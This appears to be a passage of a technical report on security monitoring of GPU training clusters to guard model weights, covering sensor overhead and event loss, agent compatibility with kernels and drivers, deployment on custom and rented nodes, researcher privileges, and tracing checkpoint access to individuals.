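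The worst loss on a single node was 0.41% of its theoretical peak, or 0.48% of its speed without monitoring. Groups of two and four nodes ran slightly faster with the scripts on, which suggests that other factors, such as temperature, affected speed at least as much as monitoring did. The runs on all eight nodes were inconclusive. Wilson did two with the scripts and two without, and two runs with identical settings differed by about 2%. Depending on which monitored run is compared with which unmonitored run, the result is a loss of 1.62% or a gain of 1.46% of peak performance.

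The scripts recorded every simulated attack, but with a lot of noise. The attack script's 1,703 domain-name lookups corresponded to 19,627 log lines, partly because the benchmark itself looks up other nodes. None of the scripts recorded file opens, which is the main limitation for protecting weights. Linpack also spends nearly all its time on arithmetic. Wilson's result is therefore good evidence that a few selective probes add little overhead during computation, but it gives little indication of their overhead during data loading or a checkpoint.

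Sekar and colleagues tested the opposite case by configuring auditd to record 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write, on a two-core laptop processor. auditd lost no records, but it made the mail-server benchmark about eight times slower and a script that repeatedly starts a small program about five times slower. Their own sensor also lost no records, even at 17 million calls a second on the 12-core machine. It increased the running time of four of their benchmarks by an average of 5.8%, or about 18% when they included three programs that make system calls as fast as possible.

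No sensible operator would record every read and write on a GPU node, so the eightfold slowdown is a warning about badly chosen rules. It is not an estimate of how much auditd would slow the node with a rule for one directory. Sekar and colleagues also caution that their design may need changes on processors with more than a dozen cores.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on that point, because they used virtual machines with 36 logical cores and repeated each experiment 30 times. Under heavy load, Sekar and colleagues' sensor lost 0% to 5% of its log data, and Zhao and colleagues' own system, NITRO, lost 0% to about 2%. QuickLog2, an older system that adds tamper protection to auditd, lost 31% while compiling the Linux kernel and 90% to 98% on the other six benchmarks. These are stress tests, but a GPU node can have more cores than these machines, and a sensor that loses no events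 on a small server may lose some there.

Houssel and colleagues compared different kinds of eBPF program on a 24-core server, averaging ten runs after ten warm-up runs. Recording new network connections or processes added between 0.8% and 1.7% to CPU time, whereas recording file creation added between 7% and 9%. Most kinds of program must also run when a call finishes to find out whether the kernel allowed the operation. When they monitored files at the kernel's security checks, this second hook raised the overhead to between 10% and 13%. LSM programs, which attach to those checks directly, needed only one hook and stayed at about 7%. The benchmark created 50,000 files of 512 KB as quickly as possible. A training job writes fewer and larger files, so the same sensor should add less overhead.

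The study's burst tests of research systems included SPADE, which takes its events from auditd. SPADE lost 91% to 99% of those events and increased the process benchmark's CPU time by 13.4%. A speed measurement is misleading when the sensor is losing most of its events, because the sensor has skipped much of its work.

### Why auditd was slow in one study and lost events in another

The likely explanation is the queue between the kernel and auditd. When it fills, the kernel can make the monitored program wait for space, up to a time limit the administrator sets. Waiting slows the program, but auditd loses no records during the wait. If the queue is still full when the time runs out, the program continues and the kernel may discard the record.

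Sekar and colleagues apparently saw the first outcome, since they concluded that auditd could hold programs back until it caught up. They had also tried every setting that might improve performance. Houssel and colleagues ran each system on virtual machines with its default settings. They counted the events that reached SPADE's finished output, so SPADE may have lost some that auditd had delivered. Zhao and colleagues report that the extra cryptographic work in QuickLog2 holds records in the kernel and prevents auditd from passing them on in time.

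This is an inference from how the systems work, and a test that varied only the queue settings would settle it. On a GPU cluster, if the kernel makes one process wait, the rest of a synchronous job waits too. If it discards records instead, the lost ones may include evidence of the theft. A longer queue helps with short bursts such as start-up, but if events keep arriving faster than auditd can write them, only narrower rules or a faster sensor will help.

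### Measurements on GPU clusters

None of these four studies involved a GPU. *SysOM-AI* (2026) provides the closest measurement on large training jobs. It describes a profiler that Alibaba has run continuously for more than a year, which uses eBPF to collect the training programs' call stacks, the timing of GPU operations and the communication between GPUs. Alibaba runs it on more than 80,000 GPUs in over 10,000 nodes, with an overhead below 0.4%. The profiler produces about 400 tebibytes of data a day, or roughly 40 gibibytes per node, a tenth of the volume that Sekar and colleagues estimated for full auditing.

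This is strong evidence that eBPF software can run continuously on production training nodes, and it makes a blanket refusal on performance grounds hard to defend. But a profiler can miss some samples and still find slow nodes, while a security sensor must catch a single file open and record who was responsible. The sensor's overhead may be higher or lower than 0.4%, depending on how often the job opens files.

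*ARGUS* (2026) describes another continuous tracing system, for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. A separate process on each host condenses the GPU events in each time window into a summary of a few kilobytes for live alerts, while complete trace files go to cheaper object storage. A security team could divide its logs in a similar way, sending a record of each checkpoint file open to the central service at once and bulk records to storage. It should keep the record of each open rather than an average, which would hide a single improper read.

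Some GPU tools slow a workload far too much to be left running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's detailed profiler, Nsight Compute, adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to running time. Reading hardware counters such as power draw and memory use once a second adds no measurable overhead. These counters can show that a GPU is busy when it should be idle, but they contain no information about files or users.

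Monitoring tools can also interfere with each other. *EROICA* (2025), which describes a troubleshooting service for production GPU clusters, reports that only one process at a time can subscribe to certain GPU measurements, so its developers had to coordinate their software with the monitor already on the host. They also found that the profiler in PyTorch, the most common training framework, took a long time to write out its data and left hooks behind in the training program. A test should therefore include the monitoring tools that already run on the node.

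Less public data is available for commercial security agents. AWS's *Measure cluster performance impact of Amazon GuardDuty EKS Agent* describes a four-second trace in which the agent's eBPF code ran 525 times and used just over one millisecond of CPU time, about 0.03% of one core. That figure excludes the agent's work outside the kernel, which AWS limits to one CPU core and 1 GB of memory. The trace did not involve a GPU workload, and AWS notes that results depend on the application. There still seems to be no public measurement of a security sensor that records file opens during a large training run.

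### Agents that crash nodes

An agent that crashes a node can delay a job more than one that slows the node down, because the whole job may have to restart from its last checkpoint. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its agent for Windows. The agent runs partly in the kernel, so the error crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the faulty file affected 8.5 million devices, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

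The incident did not affect Linux machines, but it is still relevant to GPU clusters. The faulty file was an update to the agent's detection content, and customers who had postponed new versions of the agent received it anyway. An operator who wants to protect a long training run needs control over updates to both the agent and its detection content.

eBPF's verifier reduces this risk, but the kernel can itself have faults. In June 2024 Red Hat warned that some systems running version 9.4 of its Linux distribution were crashing when CrowdStrike's agent started. Modifying the kernel's audit code is riskier still: Zhao and colleagues report that machines running QuickLog2 frequently crashed under repeated heavy load.

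Large training jobs already stop often. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. Meta attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At eight GPUs per server, the job used 2,048 nodes. A monitoring agent that crashed each node once every ten years would cause about 0.6 more interruptions a day, an increase of 7%. If it crashed each node once a year, which an office laptop user might barely notice, it would add 5.6 interruptions a day, an increase of about 70%.

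If each interruption takes 15 minutes in lost work and restarting, a crash every ten years would waste about 0.6% of the job's time, as much as the 50-millisecond delays in the earlier example. A crash every year would waste nearly 6%. A company that negotiates over a fraction of a percent of CPU time should therefore examine how often the agent fails at least as closely.

The usual precautions are to test the agent with the exact kernel and GPU driver in use, to update a few nodes first, and to postpone updates on nodes in the middle of an important run. Operators can still add new detection rules to the central service in the meantime, because those rules do not run on the node. Sensors outside the host are an alternative where even a small risk of crashes is unacceptable.

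### A test procedure

The test should start with the rules the company intends to use. On nodes that can read weights, these rules might log file opens in the checkpoint directories, program starts, logins, changes of user and outgoing connections. They should leave out individual reads and writes, and opens of ordinary training data. Testing a vendor's default settings is of little use if they don't log file opens.

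Before the first run, the company should write down how much loss it will accept. Wilson would recommend probes widely if their overhead is below 1%, recommend them only in certain circumstances if it is between 1% and 3%, and revise them if it is higher. A single figure can hide a problem in one phase, so the company should set separate limits for training speed, checkpoint time, start-up time and the 99th percentile of inference latency. It should also set a limit on lost events. For example, it might accept a loss of 0.5% in training speed and 0.1% of events.

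Each monitored run needs a matching run of the same job on the same nodes without the sensor. The order should alternate so that a gradual change in temperature or network traffic does not bias the comparison. Alternating is easier with an eBPF sensor, because an administrator can attach and detach it during a job, for instance every few hundred steps. The test should use as many nodes as possible. If only a few are available, the team should record how often long delays occur on each node and use the amplification calculation to estimate the effect on a full job.

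The number of repetitions needed depends on how much the results vary. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of 1%, the team needs about 34 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the standard deviation is 0.3%, five pairs are enough. Wilson's two pairs of eight-node runs could not have detected a loss of this size. The team should report the average loss with its confidence interval, and compare the upper end of the interval with the budget.

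The team has to measure event loss during the same runs. Houssel and colleagues did this by counting events whose true number they knew in advance. On a GPU node, the team can reuse the dummy file from the coverage audit. A small program opens the file a fixed number of times while the job is running, and the team counts the records that arrive. If the program opens the file 3,000 times and every record arrives, the loss rate is probably below 0.1%. Losses tend to come in bursts, so many of the opens should happen during start-up and checkpoints. The team should also read auditd's count of lost records, or the equivalent in another sensor, and note the log volume per node per day.

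If the sensor exceeds the budget, the first remedy is to narrow the rules, and the next is to filter events earlier. In one of Houssel and colleagues' tests, filtering events before the eBPF program ran, rather than afterwards, cut the overhead from 1.66% to 0.45%. Both speed and event loss need retesting after each change, because a sensor can also become faster by missing events it should record.

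## Installing sensors on custom images and researcher-run environments

A sensor that passes its performance test can still stop recording after a kernel update. In the hypothetical cluster of 4,000 nodes, 400 had an agent running with reduced function and 700 had no agent. On a real cluster, an unsupported kernel is a likely cause of reduced function, and many of the nodes without an agent probably run images that research teams maintain.

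### Matching the kernel, the GPU driver and the agent

Part of the GPU driver runs inside the kernel and must match the exact kernel version. NVIDIA distributes ready-made drivers in containers. According to NVIDIA's *Precompiled Driver Containers*, each container's name gives the driver series, kernel version and operating system, for example "525-5.15.0-69-generic-ubuntu22.04". NVIDIA builds these containers for five kernel variants and offers only limited support for those that customers build for other kernels.

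The network driver has to match as well. NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, a list of faults in its DGX server operating system, describes an update that replaced the network driver without rebuilding the module that gives network cards direct access to GPU memory, so the module failed to load. Another upgrade could leave DGX servers with GB200 chips unable to boot the new kernel. An operator who has found a working combination of kernel and drivers will be reluctant to change it to install a security agent.

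The agent must work with the same kernel as the GPU driver. Some agents use their own kernel module. Houssel and colleagues explain that such modules depend on internal kernel structures that change between releases, so developers must adapt them to every kernel they support. eBPF programs are more portable, but the hooks they attach to can also change. The operator therefore needs a kernel that both the GPU vendor and the agent vendor support, and there may not always be one.

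New hardware makes this harder. Canonical (2025), which publishes Ubuntu, recommends a kernel built for NVIDIA systems and the 580 series of drivers for NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks. Testing an agent only on Ubuntu's generic kernel doesn't cover this one. The racks also use Arm processors, so an agent built only for Intel and AMD processors won't run on them.

An endpoint agent may not fully support a kernel even when the operating system's vendor does. Red Hat's *CrowdStrike Agent Operating in a Reduced Functionality Mode* describes servers on one of Red Hat's extended-support channels. Red Hat still fully supported their kernels, but CrowdStrike's console flagged them as unsupported, or the agent ran with reduced function.

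Some GPU nodes run a minimal operating system that accepts new software only as containers. *Red Hat OpenShift on DGX*, a user guide copied on manuals.plus, describes one such system, Red Hat CoreOS. Its base image is immutable, and administrators add drivers and other software through Kubernetes. An agent supplied only as an ordinary Linux package does not fit this design.

Operators often respond to these constraints by pinning the kernel, or blocking its automatic updates. CrowdStrike recommends pinning until its agent supports the new kernel, then upgrading. Pinning delays security fixes. According to Houssel and colleagues, the Linux developers still provide long-term support for only two kernel series older than 6.0, 5.10 and 5.15, and support for both ends in December 2026. A distributor such as Canonical may keep patching its own version, but an operator who has pinned an old kernel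 should confirm this and set a date for moving off it.

### What agents do on an unsupported kernel

CrowdStrike's agent enters "reduced functionality mode" on kernels it does not support. Duke University's IT office relays the vendor's description in *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)*. On Linux, an agent in this mode processes no events and registers no detections, but it still sends heartbeats to show that it is installed. On Windows, an agent in this mode still monitors the system and raises alerts, but it lacks some detection patterns. A security team that knows the mode from Windows office laptops could therefore badly underestimate the problem on a Linux GPU node.

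Microsoft's Linux agent loses less when the kernel does not support its eBPF sensor, because it takes its supplementary events from Netlink instead, an older channel between the kernel and ordinary programs. According to Microsoft, Netlink supplies process events but no file-system or network-socket events. An investigator might see that Python started on a node but find no record of the checkpoint it opened. The agent's health command shows the event source in use, and a query in Microsoft's portal shows the eBPF status of every enrolled machine, so an administrator can find the affected nodes in minutes.

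Palo Alto Networks describes an "asynchronous mode" for its Cortex XDR agent on unsupported kernels. It turns off continuous event monitoring and stops sharing activity data with the company's analysis service. According to the company's compatibility page, *Linux*, operators can choose between a kernel module and an eBPF-based agent. The eBPF version should depend less on the exact kernel, but the two versions differ in features, so an operator should confirm that the chosen one records file opens.

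Agents based on eBPF can fail in the same way. Broadcom's *EDR Linux Sensor Error /virtual/main.c:2058:25* describes a Carbon Black sensor that was registered with its server but sent no events, because a kernel change had broken its eBPF collector. The fault affected Ubuntu kernels from version 6.4 and Red Hat kernels from version 5.14. Red Hat's number is lower probably because it adds newer code to its kernels without changing the main version number, so the number alone is a poor guide to compatibility. Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud Linux Sensor reporting 'Error (Contact support)' on RHEL 9.8* describes a similar failure in a related product. After a Red Hat operating system upgrade, the sensor could not load its eBPF program and either displayed an error or went into "bypass mode".

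Administrators therefore need to read console displays carefully. The Carbon Black sensor that received no events still had a health score of 50 out of 100, which an administrator could mistake for a partial fault. The central service should raise an alert whenever an agent on a node that can read weights changes mode, and administrators should repeat the dummy-file test from the coverage audit after every kernel update.

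If the invented company installed a new kernel on the 600 nodes that can read its best model just two weeks before the agent supported that kernel, it would have 8,400 node-days without records. It can avoid this by updating a few nodes first and holding back the rest until the test file appears in the central log. An urgent security fix may justify going ahead without the agent if someone has decided to accept the gap and other sensors, such as logs on the storage servers, cover it.

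### Nodes without a disk

A diskless node starts by obtaining a network address, downloading a kernel and part of the operating system, and then loading the rest from a server, as Guo and colleagues describe. Files that the node writes to its own system are normally kept in memory, so a restart erases them. If a cluster restarts nodes after jobs, as Guo and colleagues suggest, a local log lasts no longer than one job.

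The agent's own error messages disappear too. CrowdStrike's Linux agent writes them to the host's system log, according to Duke OIT's *Troubleshooting the CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor for Linux*. Unless the central service collects that log, an engineer investigating why an agent failed during last night's job will have no error messages to read. Even on a node with a disk, other messages can crowd out the useful ones. One fault in NVIDIA's list fills the kernel log so fast that old messages disappear within minutes or even seconds.

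In NIST's draft overlay, Guo, Licata and colleagues urge operators of diskless nodes to respond quickly when logging fails, because the nodes cannot store records through an outage of the central service. How much time operators have depends on the audit rules. A node that records 100 file opens a second, at auditd's average of 850 bytes each, would fill a 1 GB memory buffer in a little over three hours. A rule for the checkpoint directory that produces one record a second would take almost two weeks to fill it. A restart erases the buffer in either case, so the scheduler should wait for the agent to send its remaining records before restarting a node.

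If an administrator captures an image after the agent has enrolled, every node that starts from it may appear in the console as the same machine. Where the agent allows it, the management server should give each node a lasting identity, which also prevents repeated enrolment from leaving old registrations behind. Guo and colleagues warn that images may contain secrets such as SSH keys and need protection from unauthorised access. The same applies to images that contain the agent's enrolment key.

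### Three ways to install an agent

An operator can build the agent into the node's image. The agent then starts with the operating system, before any job, and engineers can test it with the kernel and GPU driver it will run alongside. This suits Slurm clusters that start thousands of nodes from a few images.

Sensors usually fail silently when a node runs something other than the tested combination of image, kernel and agent mode. A research team may have copied the image a year ago, before the agent was added. A node may also start with an older kernel, as in NVIDIA's workaround for the GB200 upgrade fault, which has operators boot an older kernel to repair the drivers if the server has already restarted. The image's label would be correct, but the agent might not support the running kernel. Each node should report its running kernel, image identifier and agent mode after every start, and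 the operator should compare these with the approved combination.

The agent may also fail to start for reasons unrelated to the image. Petri's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint on Linux Bug Disables Threat Protection* reports on a faulty release of Microsoft's agent and advises administrators to check that the service is still running after recent restarts.

On a Kubernetes cluster, the operator can instead run the agent as a privileged container, which has nearly full access to the host. A DaemonSet, a Kubernetes object that places a copy of a container on every matching node, starts the agent on new nodes automatically. This method works on immutable systems, and the operator can update the agent without rebuilding the image. Operators of GPU clusters often install drivers this way already. Red Hat, for example, describes a DaemonSet that puts a privileged driver container on every node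 with a GPU card.

A DaemonSet deployment fails silently when it does not match all the nodes. Operators commonly put a "taint" on GPU nodes, a mark that keeps ordinary containers off expensive hardware. If the agent's configuration lacks the matching exception, Kubernetes places no agent on those nodes and does not count them as missing. The status might show 400 of 400 agents ready on a cluster with 4,000 GPU nodes. The operator should compare the number of ready agents with the full list of nodes, including any outside Kubernetes. An agent can also run without permission to see processes in other containers, so the operator should open the test file from an ordinary job's container.

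Because the agent's container is privileged, anyone who can change the DaemonSet can run code with full rights on every node it covers. Only a few administrators should have that permission, and the cluster should log every change to the DaemonSet. A ban on privileged containers needs exceptions for the agent and the GPU driver. These exceptions should name the approved container images, because an exception for a whole group of GPU nodes would also let researchers start privileged containers there.

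The remaining option is to send jobs only to nodes that are running the agent. Each node runs a check when it starts and before each job, and the scheduler sends it no work until it passes. Slurm can do this with a script that runs before the job, and Kubernetes with a taint that a controller removes when the agent is ready. The check does not install the agent, so an operator has to combine it with one of the other methods. Its main advantage is that a node with a missing agent runs no jobs and earns no money, so operators will repair it sooner than if the problem appeared only in a security report.

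A weak check can pass a node that records nothing. A script that checks only whether the agent's process exists will pass a node whose CrowdStrike agent is in reduced functionality mode. An agent may also stop during a job that lasts for weeks, or an engineer may turn off the check during an outage and forget to restore it. An administrator can test whether the check works by stopping the agent on an idle node and confirming that the scheduler won't assign jobs to it. Comparing the list of nodes running jobs with the list of nodes that have recent events every day will catch agents that fail later.

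The operator must also decide what happens if the agent's central service becomes unreachable, because a strict check could block every new job on the cluster. One reasonable compromise is to let nodes without access to valuable weights continue for a limited time. Nodes that can read the weights would accept new jobs only if they can store their records until the service returns.

### Who controls a rented GPU node

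A company that rents GPUs may not be able to install an agent on the host. Guo and colleagues describe the usual division for cloud computing, in which the provider is responsible for physical security and the hardware's chain of trust until it hands over to the customer's operating-system image. The customer secures the operating system and the software on it. The handover point depends on the type of service.

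| Service | What the provider controls | What the customer controls | Where the customer's agent can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Building, network, firmware and management controller | The whole operating system | On the host |
| Virtual machine | Also the host's operating system and the software that runs virtual machines | The operating system inside the virtual machine | Inside the virtual machine |
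| Managed Kubernetes | The control plane and, in some services, the nodes' operating system | Containers and, in some services, the nodes | On the node, if the provider allows privileged containers |
| Managed training | The servers and the software that schedules jobs | Training code, data and access settings | Usually only inside the training container, if at all |

AWS documents how it divides security duties with its customers. Under its shared responsibility model, a customer who rents a virtual server manages the operating system, including security updates. In its managed Kubernetes service, AWS runs the control plane, and customers who manage their own nodes are responsible for the nodes' operating system. For its managed training jobs, AWS starts and stops the servers, and the customer supplies the code or container. A company that trains this way has to rely mostly on AWS's logs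 and its own storage logs to find out who read a checkpoint. Other GPU providers may divide these duties differently, and smaller ones may not have published how they divide them.

A sensor inside a virtual machine cannot record what the provider's staff do on the host. On bare metal, the provider usually keeps control of the management controller, which can restart the server or install a different operating system. If either happens, the customer may see only that the node stopped reporting. A company with valuable model weights therefore needs the provider's records of staff access, or at least a requirement that the provider report such access.

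The customer should also find out whether the provider already runs a security agent. The University of Waterloo's *Endpoint Detection and Response* warns that two agents on one machine may try to remove each other or interfere with each other's response to a threat. According to Microsoft, running its Linux agent alongside certain other security tools can hang the operating system. If only one agent can run, the customer needs a copy of the provider's events.

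Contracts can settle these points in advance. The Open Group's *Don't preclude Endpoint Detection & Response* records a requirement from the oil company Shell that an industry data platform must not prevent operators from running their own EDR on its nodes. A company renting GPUs could ask for the same right. It should also ask which host events the provider records, how long it keeps the records and how quickly it will hand them over after a break-in.

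### What researchers control

Even a correctly installed agent is of limited use if the people on the node can remove it. Researchers often have administrator rights because they need to test a driver, change a kernel setting or profile a GPU. Those rights also let them stop the agent or start an image without it, perhaps only because they suspect it is slowing their job. Central alerts for stopped agents are therefore necessary even where no one intends harm.

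Many tasks don't require full root access. The operator can offer a command for each common task, such as resetting a GPU or turning on profiling, and record who used it. Researchers who need root can get it for a few hours on nodes that can't access valuable weights. Guo, Licata and colleagues recommend that administrators use a separate, unprivileged account for their own research jobs. Root activity in the logs is then more likely to be administrative work.

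Researchers can normally install packages without special rights by putting them in their own directories. NIST's draft overlay allows this where the work requires it. As a result, the security team will not know most of the programs on the cluster.

### Why lists of permitted software break down

Research software has too many parts and changes too often for administrators to block every program that is not on an approved list, as they can on an office laptop. Guo and colleagues cite rminer, a data-mining package with 150 software dependencies, and note that users regularly modify and recompile their programs to make them faster or fix bugs. A list that identifies programs by cryptographic fingerprint needs a new entry after nearly every recompilation. If 300 researchers each produced five new programs a day, the security team would have 1,500 to approve, which would take 50 hours of work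 per day at two minutes each.

Looser allowlists are easier to maintain but do little to restrict what runs. Most AI research code is in Python, and a list that permits the Python interpreter in effect permits any Python script. A list that permits everything in researchers' own directories restricts very little. The tool that enforces the list may also conflict with the agent. Microsoft does not support its Linux agent in active mode alongside fapolicyd, the standard Linux tool for enforcing such lists. The agent's EDR functions can still work alongside fapolicyd if real-time antivirus protection is set to passive.

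Lists of expected programs are more practical on nodes that only serve a finished model. These nodes run a few known containers, and nobody should be compiling software on them. An unfamiliar program there is a good reason for an alert, especially because these nodes hold some of the most valuable weights.

On research nodes, alerts for unusual behaviour have much the same weakness as lists, because ordinary work can trigger them. Researchers attach debuggers to running programs, open tunnels to reach a notebook, start thousands of processes at once and download terabytes of data at night. If each of 300 researchers triggered a general rule twice a month, analysts would receive 7,200 alerts a year. They would probably stop reading the alerts carefully long before one came from a real attempt at theft.

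A narrower rule can use the organisation's project records. For example, it might raise an alert when a job opens a checkpoint from a project that the job's owner has not joined. New code and unusual working hours don't trigger such a rule, but it needs an up-to-date list of project members and a reliable way to link the process that opened the file to the person responsible for it.

### Tying a process to a person

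Suppose a sensor reports that a process on node 812 opened a checkpoint at 02:14. The record contains the process ID, user ID, program name and control group (cgroup) ID, the same fields that Houssel and colleagues' test programs recorded. A cgroup is a set of processes that the kernel manages together. Container software and schedulers normally create one for each container or job.

The investigator first needs to know which container or job the cgroup belonged to. On Kubernetes nodes, the cgroup's name usually contains the container ID, and on Slurm nodes that use cgroups, it contains the job number. The sensor may record only a numeric cgroup ID, which has no meaning on another node or after a restart. The agent should look up the cgroup's name while the job is running and send it with the event.

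The scheduler's records link the job to the account that submitted it. The user ID in the sensor's record is a useful check, but it can mislead because many containers run as root or as a fixed user chosen by whoever built the image. Two researchers' jobs may therefore have the same user ID. On a cluster where the user ID should match the submitting account, a mismatch is worth investigating.

A researcher who logs in to a compute node directly may be outside any job. Slurm's pam_slurm_adopt login module rejects users without a job on the node, as NIST's draft recommends. It places accepted sessions in the job's cgroup, so commands the researcher types are also linked to the job.

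Notebooks make it harder to trace an action to the code that caused it. A notebook server may run for days, and all the code a researcher enters runs in the same Python process. The sensor will record that this process opened a checkpoint, but not which piece of code made it do so. If several people share the server, the sensor will not identify the person either. The simplest remedy for sharing is to give each person a separate notebook server that runs as a job under their own account.

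In a long session, an event can occur days after the login that explains it. Guo, Licata and colleagues advise operators not to log out users with running jobs, since someone who appears inactive may be waiting for another node to finish. They also recommend tools such as tmux, which keep a program running after its user disconnects. If a session has lasted ten days and the central service keeps logs searchable for seven, an analyst will no longer be able to find the login record there. Operators should keep login records searchable for longer than the longest session they permit.

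The last step is to trace the account to a person, which a shared service account prevents. If 30 researchers submit training jobs through the same account, the records can at best narrow the source to those 30. Automated pipelines often need such an account, but the system that submits the jobs can require each researcher to sign in, and it can record their name in a job field they cannot edit. Guo, Licata and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication whenever a user changes identity within the cluster. A log of those changes would show who was using a shared account and when.

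A quarterly test can check the whole chain. Someone outside the security team opens the dummy file from a batch job, a notebook and a direct login, and an analyst then tries to identify that person using only the central log. If the analyst can trace the access only to a container or a service account, the log is missing the information needed to link it to a person.

### Researchers' objections and how to meet them

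Researchers have good reasons to be wary of agents on their nodes. The most familiar is lost computing time, but an agent can also break jobs. Simpson (2025), in *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux*, traced crashes during container operations to memory corruption by one of Falcon's kernel modules. Many training jobs start in containers, so a fault like this could stop a job as it begins. Microsoft reports that one version of Oracle Linux's kernel hangs when Microsoft's eBPF sensor is running.

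Updates can also break GPU software when no security agent is involved. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for DGX systems describes an upgrade that installed the GPU driver incorrectly on systems with an older kernel, so the server crashed at the next restart. Researchers who have lost days to such failures will resist any change to a working node. An operator can reduce the disruption by combining kernel, driver and agent updates in one tested image, and by letting each team choose a restart date before a fixed deadline.

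It also helps if the people who impose an agent have used it themselves. When Argonne National Laboratory introduced CrowdStrike, Stacey (2023) told researchers in *Belated January Newsletter* about running it without problems since the previous May. That is weak evidence about GPU nodes, but a similar trial on a few research nodes, with results open to everyone, would answer the objection better than a vendor's assurance.

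EDR also raises privacy concerns. The University of Waterloo calls it "necessarily invasive" because it monitors running processes, their network connections and the files they open. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) tells its staff that CrowdStrike records logins, application use and file access, but not keystrokes or the contents of documents and messages. CMU's IT staff may view only part of the data, for systems they support directly. On a GPU node, file paths and commands can still reveal an unannounced project or a password typed on the command line.

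A written policy can address much of this concern. It should state what the agent records, who can search the data, for what purposes and for how long, and it should prohibit using the records to judge how hard people work. The central service should log analysts' searches, because a spy could also use the records. Recording only logins, program starts and file events in checkpoint directories collects far less about a person than recording every file event.

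Some nodes will still need an exemption. Argonne's exemption covers "any incompatible systems" as well as supercomputer compute nodes. An exemption this broad could last for years if nobody checks whether a newer agent has solved the problem. UC San Diego asks applicants to state the reason, the effect on performance, the substitute safeguards and the length of the exemption, and it can revoke the exemption if someone exploits the system. An AI company could also ask for the exact kernel and driver versions, and test the agent again when either changes.

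Researchers can be given the most freedom on a separate exploratory cluster that holds no sensitive weights. They can have root there, install what they like and run with few sensors, because an intruder would find little worth stealing. Walker, Dessouky and Stradling (2025), in *Pragmatic Security Audits*, describe a supercomputer with several trust zones that combined open access for research collaboration with a strongly protected management system. They caution that an intruder who takes over one zone will generally try to enter the next.

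To keep the two clusters separate, the exploratory cluster should not mount the storage that holds the weights, have credentials for it, or share administrator accounts with the protected cluster. A simple test is to run a job on the exploratory cluster that tries to open a dummy file in the protected storage. The attempt should fail, and if it reaches the storage system, it should appear in the storage log.

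Code and models also move between the two clusters. A tampered package that a researcher installed on the exploratory cluster could reach the protected one with the next training script, so the operator should rebuild the software on the protected cluster from reviewed sources. An exploratory model may turn out to be valuable, so the company needs a threshold, such as the amount of computing used or a score on its internal tests, above which it moves the model to the protected cluster and deletes the old copies.

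Keeping a separate cluster for exploratory work may waste more compute than monitoring every node. If the hypothetical company reserved 400 of its 4,000 nodes for this work and they were idle 30% of the time, it would lose the output of 120 nodes. If a sensor slowed the whole cluster by 1%, it would lose the output of 40. A company that cannot keep a second cluster busy may do better to install sensors everywhere and give researchers root only on a small pool of nodes that cannot reach the weights.

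## Checking what machine-learning tools record about model access

A sensor on a GPU node records file paths and process IDs, which an analyst then has to match to a model and a person. The tools that researchers use to run jobs and store models already use names such as "Orion, version 12", which may make it easier to identify the model in their logs. Most of these tools record the job, the web request or the registry change, but they don't record who read the weights.

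### What a useful record contains

Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists what an audit log should record, including who did something, to what, when and from where. For a model load, six fields cover this information.

The record should identify a named individual or an account that only one person can use. It has to show a read of the weights, because a program can look up where the files are without opening them. It must give the exact model version, since a label such as "latest" may point to a different checkpoint later. It also needs the time, the machine or network address the request came from, whether the read succeeded and, ideally, how much data it returned.

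Even a complete record is of little use if the user can edit it or if it expires before anyone investigates. W&B's *Track user activity with audit logs* describes strict rules on both points for organisations subject to the US health-privacy law HIPAA, which must keep audit logs for at least six years where nobody inside or outside the organisation can change or delete them. HIPAA doesn't cover model weights, but protection from editing and long retention make sense for their access logs too.

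Much of what an experiment tracker stores does not meet the first condition. A tracker is a database of training runs, and most of its entries come from the researcher's own script, which records the settings, the results and perhaps the starting checkpoint. These entries are useful for reproducing an experiment, but as evidence of access they are only a statement by the user.

### Schedulers and orchestrators

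Slurm keeps no job records until an administrator configures somewhere to store them, according to Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits*. Most clusters that charge for or ration computing time will have this set up. The manual for *sacct*, the command that displays the records, lists more than 100 fields, including the user, the command that submitted the job, the working directory, the nodes, the start and end times and the exit code. No field records which files or models the job opened.

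Slurm can also store each job's script and environment variables if an administrator sets two flags. The script may contain the path of a checkpoint, which makes it the best clue to model access in Slurm's records. But it shows only what the researcher asked the job to do, and a script that starts a Python program with a separate configuration file may not mention the model. Environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, so few people should be able to read them.

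Job records can also go missing. If Slurm's database is down long enough, the queue of waiting records fills and Slurm starts to drop them. Administrators can also set Slurm to delete old records after a fixed period to keep the database small, and Slurm does not archive the deleted job records unless someone turns on archiving.

Kubernetes has an audit log, but it too is off until an administrator supplies a policy file, which sets the level of detail for each type of request. At the "Metadata" level, Kubernetes records the user, the time, the type of request and the object, which for a new job means only its name. The "Request" level adds the body of the request. For a new job, the body contains the container image, the command and the storage volumes, so it can show that somebody started a job with the weights directory attached.

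Some fields in a Kubernetes audit event can be misleading. *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that the client can set every source address except the last, and advises against trusting the client's description of its own software. The user field can also mislead, because when a researcher creates a job, a Kubernetes controller creates the container under its own account. An investigator has to trace the container back to the job to find the researcher.

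The bigger limitation is that the audit log covers only requests to Kubernetes. It can show that someone opened a shell in a running container, but not what they typed there. A program that opens a checkpoint inside the container makes no request to Kubernetes, so the log doesn't record it at any audit level.

### Notebooks, distributed programs and training libraries

A Jupyter notebook server runs code that a researcher types into a browser. By default, it logs mostly start-up messages, warnings and errors, and it logs successful web requests only at the debugging level. An administrator can also collect events when someone opens or saves a file through the browser interface. These events usually miss checkpoint loads, because researchers normally load checkpoints from code, which bypasses the interface. JupyterHub, which starts a separate server for each user, records logins and server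 starts, so an administrator can at least connect a person to a notebook server.

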